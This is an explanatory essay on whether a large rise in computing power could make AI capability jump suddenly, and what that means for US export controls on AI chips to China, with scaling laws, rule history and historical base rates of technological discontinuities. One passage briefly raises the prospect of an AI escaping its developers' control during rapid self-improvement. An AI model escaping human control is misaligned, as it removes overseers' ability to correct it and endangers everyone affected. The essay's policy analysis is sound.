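# Would a large increase in computing power cause a sudden jump in AI capability, and what follows for restricting AI chip sales?

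## AI chips, computing power and the rules on selling them to China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips that developers use to build advanced AI. One of several reasons supporters give for the restrictions is that AI capability could jump suddenly once a developer has enough computing power. A country that had sold the chips would then learn only afterwards what it had helped to build. Judging that argument requires knowing what the chips do and what US law allows.

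### Chips, training runs and stocks

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, mostly the multiplications and additions that make up a neural network. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the leading designer is Nvidia, an American company. People in the field call the computing power these chips supply *compute* and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. With less precise number formats, and under favourable conditions, it can run nearly four times as fast, so two correct published figures for the same chip can differ widely.

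US regulators partly correct for this with a rating called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the number format used. The H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, rates about 15,800.

A training run is a single long job that produces one model. A run that used 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, a fairly normal rate, would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A *compute stock* is all the AI chips that a developer or country can use at a given time, owned or rented. National stocks are far larger than any one run needs. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about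 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips. The largest US training runs of the time used about 100,000 chips, roughly 2% of the Chinese total by number. Harithas concludes that China's ability to train a leading model depends on whether it can bring enough chips together for one laboratory, not on its national total.

### From compute to capability

In pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model, developers train the model to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Chinchilla is a useful example because DeepMind published its size, the amount of training data and the formula behind it in 2022. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla required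 roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The cluster of 100,000 H100s described above could do that much arithmetic in about four hours.

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen; lower is better. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, data and model size grow. DeepMind's, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, was

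L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is a minimum loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. With ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, the loss falls to about 1.86. The formula contains no sudden jumps, but it predicts only loss, while buyers and people worried about AI care about what a model can do.

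After pretraining, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in January 2025 that this stage alone had raised its R1-Zero model's score on a competition mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%. Formulas fitted to pretraining loss do not cover such gains.

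Running a trained model, called inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 140 billion operations per token for a model of Chinchilla's size. This is tiny compared with the computation used in training, but it is repeated for every token and every user. The amount of computing power an owner has therefore matters even if they train no models, because it limits how many copies of a model they can run at once.

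AI capability depends on methods and data as well as compute, and these improve too. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that the training compute needed for the same capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a result that needs 6 × 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^25 FLOP a year from now. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer that doubles its compute while efficiency rises sixfold has twelve times as much effective compute. A developer with a fixed supply of chips can therefore still improve its models if it keeps up with new methods.

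The sixfold estimate depends on measuring capability over several years, which is hard to do with a single benchmark. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%, so a benchmark separates models only during the short period when their scores fall in between. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, with collaborators from Google DeepMind, combined about 40 benchmarks. Their statistical model gives each AI model a single capability number, like a chess rating, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve relates capability to score. Fitting the statistical model to about 200 AI models produced a *capability index*; Epoch's public version is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. On the paper's scale, the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its GPT-5. In simulated data, the method could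 detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. As the researchers admit, a single number hides real differences between models. Any benchmark that developers have trained for will also distort it.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, released the first controls on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025), the controls aimed to keep top-end processing power from China's military and surveillance agencies. They cut off sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's A100, then two years old.

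Analysts usually see a broader idea behind the controls, drawn from the scaling laws: better models need more compute, so limiting a rival's compute limits its models. CSIS says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. If so, controls that have little effect at first would have more as the minimum rises. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the purpose in similar terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Both are outsiders' interpretations from years later. Neither depends on a sudden jump in capability, since the argument holds if models improve steadily with more compute.

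Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for the Chinese market with slower chip-to-chip links. It sold about 790,000 of them, according to CSIS, before the bureau revised the rule in October 2023 to cover these chips. The revised rule dropped the link-speed test and relied on TPP and TPP per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply, with a TPP of about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H200's.

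In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security went much further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the diffusion rule. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added a control on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain closed models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells (2025), another law firm. They never had to comply, because that May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until November 2026, although people often call the May announcement a repeal. Morrison Foerster describe a long period of uncertainty about which parts of the rule still applied.

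The administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and told the company in July that it could resume them. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, got the same clearance for its MI308. The government then announced a 15% fee on the sales, which Becher calls unprecedented.

### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. Boak (2025) noted in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* that the permission excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the coming Rubin generation. The government would take a 25% cut in exchange, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025).

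The legal text followed on January 15, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then officials had worked under a presumption of denial, refusing applications by default. The new rule told them to judge each one on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both fit; faster chips remain under the presumption of denial. An applicant must also certify, among other things, that

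- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there;
- the exports will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for American users;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

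The volume cap allows Nvidia to ship one H200 to China for every two it ships to American customers, so it sets no fixed number of chips. The bureau explained that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This standard is relative, but the argument from a sudden jump concerns the absolute amount of compute held by one developer, which a ratio cap does not address. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, gave a commercial reason for the change, saying in the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) release that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

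The United States collects the 25% through an import tariff. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, but the chips are made abroad, chiefly in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China must first enter the United States, where the laboratory tests it. In *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), the White House announced a 25% duty on imports of chips such as the H200 and MI325X, with an exemption for those that support the American technology supply chain. The law firm Pillsbury points out in *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) that the exemptions cover nearly every domestic use, so in practice the duty falls on chips headed for China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is presumably why the government taxes the chips as imports. Pillsbury also notes that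 importers might be able to avoid the duty, because goods brought in only for testing and re-export can sometimes enter duty-free under a temporary bond.

### The position in early December 2026

On November 19, 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee of the House of Representatives disclosed how the bureau had used its new discretion. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that by May 11, 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. Nvidia and AMD had asked for more than 3.4 million, so the bureau approved about a quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, says the approvals began in December 2025. The bureau approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and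 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, which together make up less than a third of the total. The Pentagon lists all four companies as having links to the Chinese military.

A licence permits a sale but does not show that one took place. Nvidia described what it had sent as "limited shipments" and gave no number in that statement. Adding all 879,868 approved chips to China's compute stock would therefore include chips that may not have been delivered.

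Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy American chips could also rent time on them in other countries, because the bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing capacity is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology firms.

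The Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for this business on November 19, 2026 (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of compute, equivalent to about 760 H200s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Linked data centres count as one, and the requirement also applies if an operator switches to serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

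The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It also formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, and the Commerce Department only issued it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had resisted the rule to the end.

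In the same week, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China, despite the approvals it held. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the sale of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits. A bureau spokesperson told ABC News that day that the January rule was still the basis for H200 licensing. Going into December, US law still allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China under licence, but the company was not doing so.

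## The argument from a sudden jump, and what counts as sudden

Whether Nvidia should sell H200s to China at all is still in dispute. People who oppose such sales for fear of a sudden jump seldom set out their reasoning in full. It has five premises:

1. AI capability can rise abruptly when a developer's compute rises a lot.
2. Chip sales would give the buyer such a rise.
3. The buyer would then reach a dangerous capability that it would otherwise reach much later or not at all.
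4. Others would have too little warning to respond.
5. Refusing the sale lowers this risk at an acceptable cost.

If all five are true, the seller's government should refuse the sale.

Premise 1 is a claim about AI that experiments can test. Premise 2 is a matter of counting how many chips the buyer would gain, compared with those it already owns, rents or can get elsewhere. Premise 3 combines a claim about AI, that the extra compute puts something dangerous within reach, with a guess about the buyer, who may only want the chips for something harmless, such as running a shopping assistant. Premise 4 depends as much on how quickly governments act as on how quickly AI improves. Premise 5 is only about policy, so a critic can reject it without any view on how AI progresses. Mueller disputes it in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, arguing that the controls push Chinese firms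 towards local suppliers and so build the rival that Washington fears.

### The same conclusion without a jump

The conclusion can hold even if premise 1 is false. Suppose capability rises smoothly with effective compute, and the buyer's effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year because its compute doubles and its efficiency rises sixfold. A sale that doubles the buyer's compute overnight then puts it ahead of schedule by log 2 / log 12 of a year, or a little over three months. Ten times the compute puts it ahead by about eleven months. The buyer reaches every later capability that much sooner, including the dangerous ones, though without an abrupt jump. If those capabilities are dangerous enough, a gain of a few months may be reason to refuse the sale.

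Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, argues for strict controls on roughly these grounds. Its *2028* (2026) starts from scaling laws and adds that the experiments that lead to better algorithms also need compute, so an advantage in compute compounds. The company thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories if they close the loopholes in the current rules. It dislikes the word "race" because it sees no finish line at which one side wins.

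The dangers Anthropic describes are automated surveillance, better military systems and hacking, which grow with capability and don't depend on crossing a threshold. Its main example is Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain from the controls it recommends. That is a reason to check its figures, but it doesn't show that its reasoning is wrong.

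Controls also limit how much AI a country can run, regardless of what it can train. An issue brief from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that, if the controls work, a large part of their effect is that China can run much less AI. That would hold even if Chinese companies copied the best American models, since a copied model needs as many chips to run as the original.

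Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has another reason for wanting export controls, which applies whether progress is abrupt or merely fast. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that leading developers slow down so that work on safety can keep up. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the essay also urged the US government to refuse China both powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. The two requests belong together because a country that slows its own laboratories loses its lead unless its rival slows down too. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again combined them, calling for legal speed limits for developers and no loosening of export controls.

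A sudden jump would matter mainly because it would take away the chance to adjust. If gains are steady, a government can approve some sales, watch what the buyers build, and stop if it dislikes the results. But if capability can jump, everything the buyers build before the jump may look harmless, so a good record with past sales is weak evidence about the next one.

### Four meanings of "sudden"

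People who call AI progress sudden may have any of four things in mind:

- a *discontinuity*, which is a single step that delivers many years of progress at the previous rate;
- a *trend break*, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress, without a single large step;
- progress that is fast but continuous, so that capability passes through every level in between, only quickly;
- a smooth change that nobody forecast.

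Amodei claims in his September essay that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors.

A hypothetical case shows how much the four can differ. A laboratory's compute rises tenfold overnight. Three months later, it finishes its next model, which scores 60% on a benchmark where the previous model scored 30%.

Whether the doubled score is a discontinuity depends on the scores before it. Suppose the laboratory's model from a year earlier had scored 10%. On the standard (logistic) version of the S-shaped curve that relates capability to score, the step from 30% to 60% equals about eleven months of progress at the old pace. If effective compute had been growing twelvefold a year, a tenfold increase should produce about that much progress, so the doubled score would be most of a year's progress arriving early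 rather than a discontinuity.

Now suppose instead that the earlier model had scored 27.5%. At that slower rate of progress, going from 30% to 60% would have taken about ten years. Based on the earlier relation between compute and score, ten times the compute should have raised the score to only about 32%. Something other than ordinary scaling must explain the rest of the gain, so this would be a real discontinuity on that benchmark. The score doubles in both cases, so a headline reporting only the doubling would not distinguish them.

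Whether a jump is visible also depends on the measure. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. If the laboratory spent all its new compute on reinforcement learning, its pretraining loss would stay the same even as its benchmark score doubled, so someone who tracked only loss would miss the improvement.

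A single model cannot show a trend break. If the laboratory's later models improve at the old pace from the new, higher level, the extra compute gave a one-off gain. If the laboratory uses the chips to run more research and its later models improve faster than before, the rate of progress has changed. Distinguishing between the two would take at least two or three more models.

Whether the progress was continuous depends on whether one plots it against compute or time. In the version where the earlier model scored 10%, models trained with two and five times the old compute would have scored about 38% and 51%. These scores form a smooth curve when plotted against compute, but a step when plotted against time, because the compute increased all at once. This distinction is probably the most useful one for chip sales, since a large shipment can cause a sudden jump in capability even if capability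 rises smoothly with compute.

Forecasts depend on what the forecaster knows. The laboratory could have predicted 60% beforehand by training a few small models and fitting a curve to their results. A foreign government that did not know about the new chips would have predicted much less. Outsiders are often in that position. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges at the start that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories. The company proposes that developers publish, among other things, how they divide up their compute. In the invented case, publishing that figure would have removed most of the surprise.

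Premise 4 requires that the time between the first sign others can see and the dangerous capability be shorter than the time they need to respond. It does not depend on any one of these four meanings. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to close the gap that Nvidia had exploited with its A800 and H800 chips. If progress runs smoothly from first sign to danger in six months, a government that needs a year will respond too late. Even a prompt rule would stop only later shipments, because the buyer keeps the chips it already has.

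A sudden jump satisfies premise 4 most easily, since the buyer's earlier models would give no sign of it. But if the jump depended on compute alone, American laboratories should reach it first because they have more compute, and the US government could learn of the danger from them. The buyer would get there first only if it put more chips into one project than any American laboratory had, or if it found a better method. So there might well be a warning, though perhaps only after the chips had been shipped.

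A trend break leaves more time to respond, if someone is measuring AI capability. The capability index of Ho and colleagues should detect a large break within a few months, but only if outsiders can test the models. For a smooth change that nobody forecast, the remedy may be better forecasting and disclosure, which cost less than a ban on sales.

### Two poles of the policy debate

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that most confident advice on AI policy rests on hidden assumptions about the future. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, when the government wrote the first controls, and Tal Feldman had built AI systems for the government. They reduce these assumptions to three questions. Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far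 outpaces humans and can improve itself, or level off for an extended period? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on using AI widely and copying American advances later?

Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. Sullivan and Feldman spell out what to do about export controls in only four of them, the ones in which China is racing:

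| AI progress | Catching up | Advice on export controls if China is racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Tighten them as far as anyone can enforce them |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Essentially useless if China has its own good chips; otherwise a way to buy time |
| Levels off | Hard | Keep them to slow China, without hindering the spread of American AI abroad |
| Levels off | Easy | Less benefit, and in extreme cases harmful to that spread |

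None of the three questions is about suddenness. The first is about how far AI will go, and superintelligence could arrive through a jump or a long series of ordinary steps. The second and third bear on premise 3, whether the buyer would use the chips to push the frontier, and premise 5, whether refusing to sell them would hold the buyer back for long. Since the answers are uncertain, Sullivan and Feldman recommend testing each policy against the world that seems most likely, then hedging against the worst worlds, above all the one in the table's first row. They add that the choice of policy partly determines which world arrives, since looser chip controls make catching up easier.

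Sullivan called the decision to allow H200 sales "nuts". MacCarthy took the opposite view in February, in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). MacCarthy accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were close and only the best American chips could produce it, because a delay of a few years would have let American firms get there first and gain a permanent advantage. But scaling, MacCarthy wrote, "seems to have hit a wall", a judgement that models released over the next nine months made out of date. Chinese companies were also building capable models, and one of them, Zhipu, had matched American coding ability using only Chinese chips. On this view, if superintelligence isn't close, the controls would shut American suppliers out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones.

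Part of this argument holds whether or not AI progress has stalled. If Chinese laboratories can reach similar results with Chinese chips, refusing to sell American ones achieves less. But the absence of superintelligence does not by itself justify looser controls. In the third row of the table, AI levels off and catching up is hard, and Sullivan and Feldman still want the controls. MacCarthy's case therefore also depends on the claim that copying is easy, and the evidence for that is separate from the evidence about scaling.

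A plateau would also be poor evidence against a discontinuity, because a discontinuity is by definition a departure from the previous rate. Slow progress in 2025 could not have ruled out a jump in 2026, and fast progress now does not show that one is coming. The two sides often argue about how soon powerful AI will arrive, which is a separate question, since a capability can arrive soon without a jump and a jump can be decades away. ICLE, for example, describes the case for controls as resting on a forecast of two to three years.

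By December 2026 the dispute had moved to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a spectrum that runs from using AI to write code and tune chips, which laboratories have done for years, to models that build their successors with no human help, which are not yet possible but may be close. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect that last stage to give the leader a decisive advantage, and think the United States has a short time to use its lead in compute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, treats it as another step in normal development, and argues that tighter controls would only push China to make its own chips sooner. The two sides disagree mainly about premises 1 and 3, and also about premise 5.

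### Whether being first would last

Much of the alarm about a jump comes from the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead, in technology and other areas, large enough to make world domination possible. In a 2025 comment on export controls, Anthropic said that the first nation to develop powerful AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage", and concluded that the time for controls was now. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a possible "phase change" after which the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. Aschenbrenner argues that if AI improves itself rapidly, a lead of a few months could be the difference between AI of roughly human ability and AI well beyond it.

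Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that there is any level of capability at which AI lets its owner dominate even a rival one level below. If levels are numbered from 1 upwards, level 30 might defeat level 15 but not level 29. A country would then need a very large lead, which is hard to build and keep. Rivals can train their own models on the leader's outputs, or steal the model itself, since AI companies cannot currently keep out a determined state. A rival that expects to lose everything may also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

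Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that rapid self-improvement might open up a large gap before any of that happened. They reply that it would also make developers more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no country has the advantage. This is a good objection to racing, but it is no reassurance to a government deciding whether to sell chips, because an AI that escaped its developers' control in China would be at least as dangerous as one that obeyed them.

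The military effects are just as contested. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would remove the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

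Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues on practical grounds against a lasting lead. America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The gap between the best American and Chinese models, once 12 to 14 months by Graylin's account, shrank to two or three months as chip controls tightened. Armed forces are also slow to adopt new models. American certification for classified work can take more than a year, and planners of a recent operation against Iran reportedly used a 20-month-old model. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to smuggling, rented chips and the copying of American models, all of which better enforcement could reduce. The size of the gap alone does not show whether Graylin or Anthropic is right.

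These doubts count most against the version of premise 3 in which the danger is domination, because a Chinese buyer would have to overtake American laboratories and then pull far ahead, starting with less computing power. They count for much less if the danger is a wave of computer break-ins or a new biological weapon. Graylin notes that another developer's public model soon matched Mythos at hacking, and takes this as proof that such advantages are temporary, but a few weeks may be long enough to break into a power grid.

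Belief in a decisive advantage can do harm even if the belief is false. A state that fears it is about to fall hopelessly behind has a motive for sabotage or a preventive attack, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. This bears on premise 5, because if Washington defends its chip controls as a way to win permanent superiority, Beijing has reason to believe it. The resulting danger is one of the drawbacks of refusing to sell.

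## How often other technologies have jumped

Premise 1 would be easier to believe if other technologies had often leapt ahead of their past trends. AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept expanding until 2020.

### The search for jumps

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching the web for graphs with abrupt steps. It finished 21 case studies covering 38 trends and left about fifty suggestions unexamined.

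For each trend, the researchers estimated the past rate of progress. They converted the gain from each new record into years of progress at that rate, then subtracted the years that had passed since the previous record. Suppose the record was 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress, so subtracting the five years gives a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly departed from it.

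They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. These occurred in 12 of the 38 trends and came from ten events:

| Event | Measure | Size of jump, in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
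| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military payload | About 500 |
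| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The jumps had different causes. The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when aeroplanes could first cross without stopping. Aeroplanes had been getting gradually faster since 1903, and by 1919 they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Anyone tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

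The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. It never filled its holds. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, may also have been possible for years before anyone thought it worth building. These two, both poor investments, are the nearest parallels to a developer suddenly putting far more chips into one project.

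### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

An explosive's power by weight is usually measured as the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same work as one kilogram of it. This number rose from about 0.5 for gunpowder to about 2 for the best chemical explosives of the early 1940s, which is two doublings in roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. That is about eleven more doublings, which would have taken five or six thousand years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and values and estimates about seven thousand years. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than three thousand.

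Explosive power per dollar does not seem to have made a similar jump. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $335 million to build and had the force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT, or about $16,800 a ton. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises that to $111,000. The TNT price covers only the explosive, so complete conventional bombs cost more than $10,500 a ton. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that cost may not have jumped because people care a great deal about it and constantly look for small savings, which tends to make progress smooth.

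*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the wartime atomic bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing, and that by 1950 nuclear weapons cost a tenth as much. So the jump in explosive power in 1945 took about five years to become a large military advantage.

People often compare adding compute to AI with adding uranium to a pile until it reaches critical mass. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that reaching critical mass is a different event from the jump in explosive power. A pile does go from nearly inert to extremely reactive as it gets more fuel. But the seven-thousand-year jump in explosive power came mainly from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, so it isn't evidence of what happens when someone adds more of the same ingredient.

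Despite its fame, penicillin produced no jump in the trends AI Impacts checked. US deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated, fell steeply in the 1940s, but never by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. The fastest fall came slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, penicillin may not have been much more effective than the previous drug for patients who took either. It was much less unpleasant, so more people probably completed the treatment.

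### What the base rate says about AI

The researchers describe 32% (12 trends out of 38) as a rough upper limit on the chance that a given technology will jump, because they picked cases that looked likely to show a jump. They also expect many small errors in the data, and the label "robust" rests on one researcher's judgement.

Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Twelve seemed to have made a big jump. Sempere guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or about 10% after rounding up. The guess is reasonable because AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. But Sempere judged most cases from their Wikipedia entries. For AI, Sempere raised the estimate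 to 30% on instinct, and acknowledged having no principled method for doing so.

A low base rate offers limited reassurance about AI, because the studies measure jumps by how many years ahead of the trend they are, and AI moves fast. In the discussion under Sempere's essay, one commenter imagined a secret American AI project with a budget of a trillion dollars, ten thousand times the usual amount. On the trend of the time, it would have been slightly less than four years ahead. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years, so it would not have counted this project. It also did not count AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, because AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a trend based on two years of data. A government worried about chip sales would care about a four-year lead, and probably about a one-year lead too.

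The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked a feature of a product that was not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends measured roughly how well a product did its job, and AI Impacts counted no large jump in any of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that a jump is more likely on some narrow AI benchmark than in general usefulness. A jump in a narrow ability could still be dangerous if that ability is hacking.

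A jump on a graph also doesn't necessarily mean a jump in effects. The 1858 telegraph cable worked for about a month and needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Gradual progress can also have sudden effects. European shipbuilding had improved gradually, but the Aztecs saw only the result. Another commenter on Sempere's essay asked whether progress in large ships looked continuous to them.

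Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. AI Impacts made this comparison quickly and recommends checking it. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect progress to stay faster than before.

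Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long predicted abrupt AI progress, rejects this use of history in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argues that base rates work well for things that closely resemble past cases, such as this year's Christmas shopping, but that people cannot agree on what AI resembles. The economist Robin Hanson compares it with the arrival of farming and of industry, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with the steady improvement of computer chips. This disagreement is a fair reason to be cautious about any base rate, but anyone predicting a jump still needs an argument about AI itself.

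### The comparison with chimpanzees

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will be an exception. It finds none of them convincing but treats the question as open. The argument most relevant to compute compares human and chimpanzee brains. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two species diverged only a few million years ago, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. If a fourfold increase in brain size can make that much difference, a similar increase in compute might do the same for AI.

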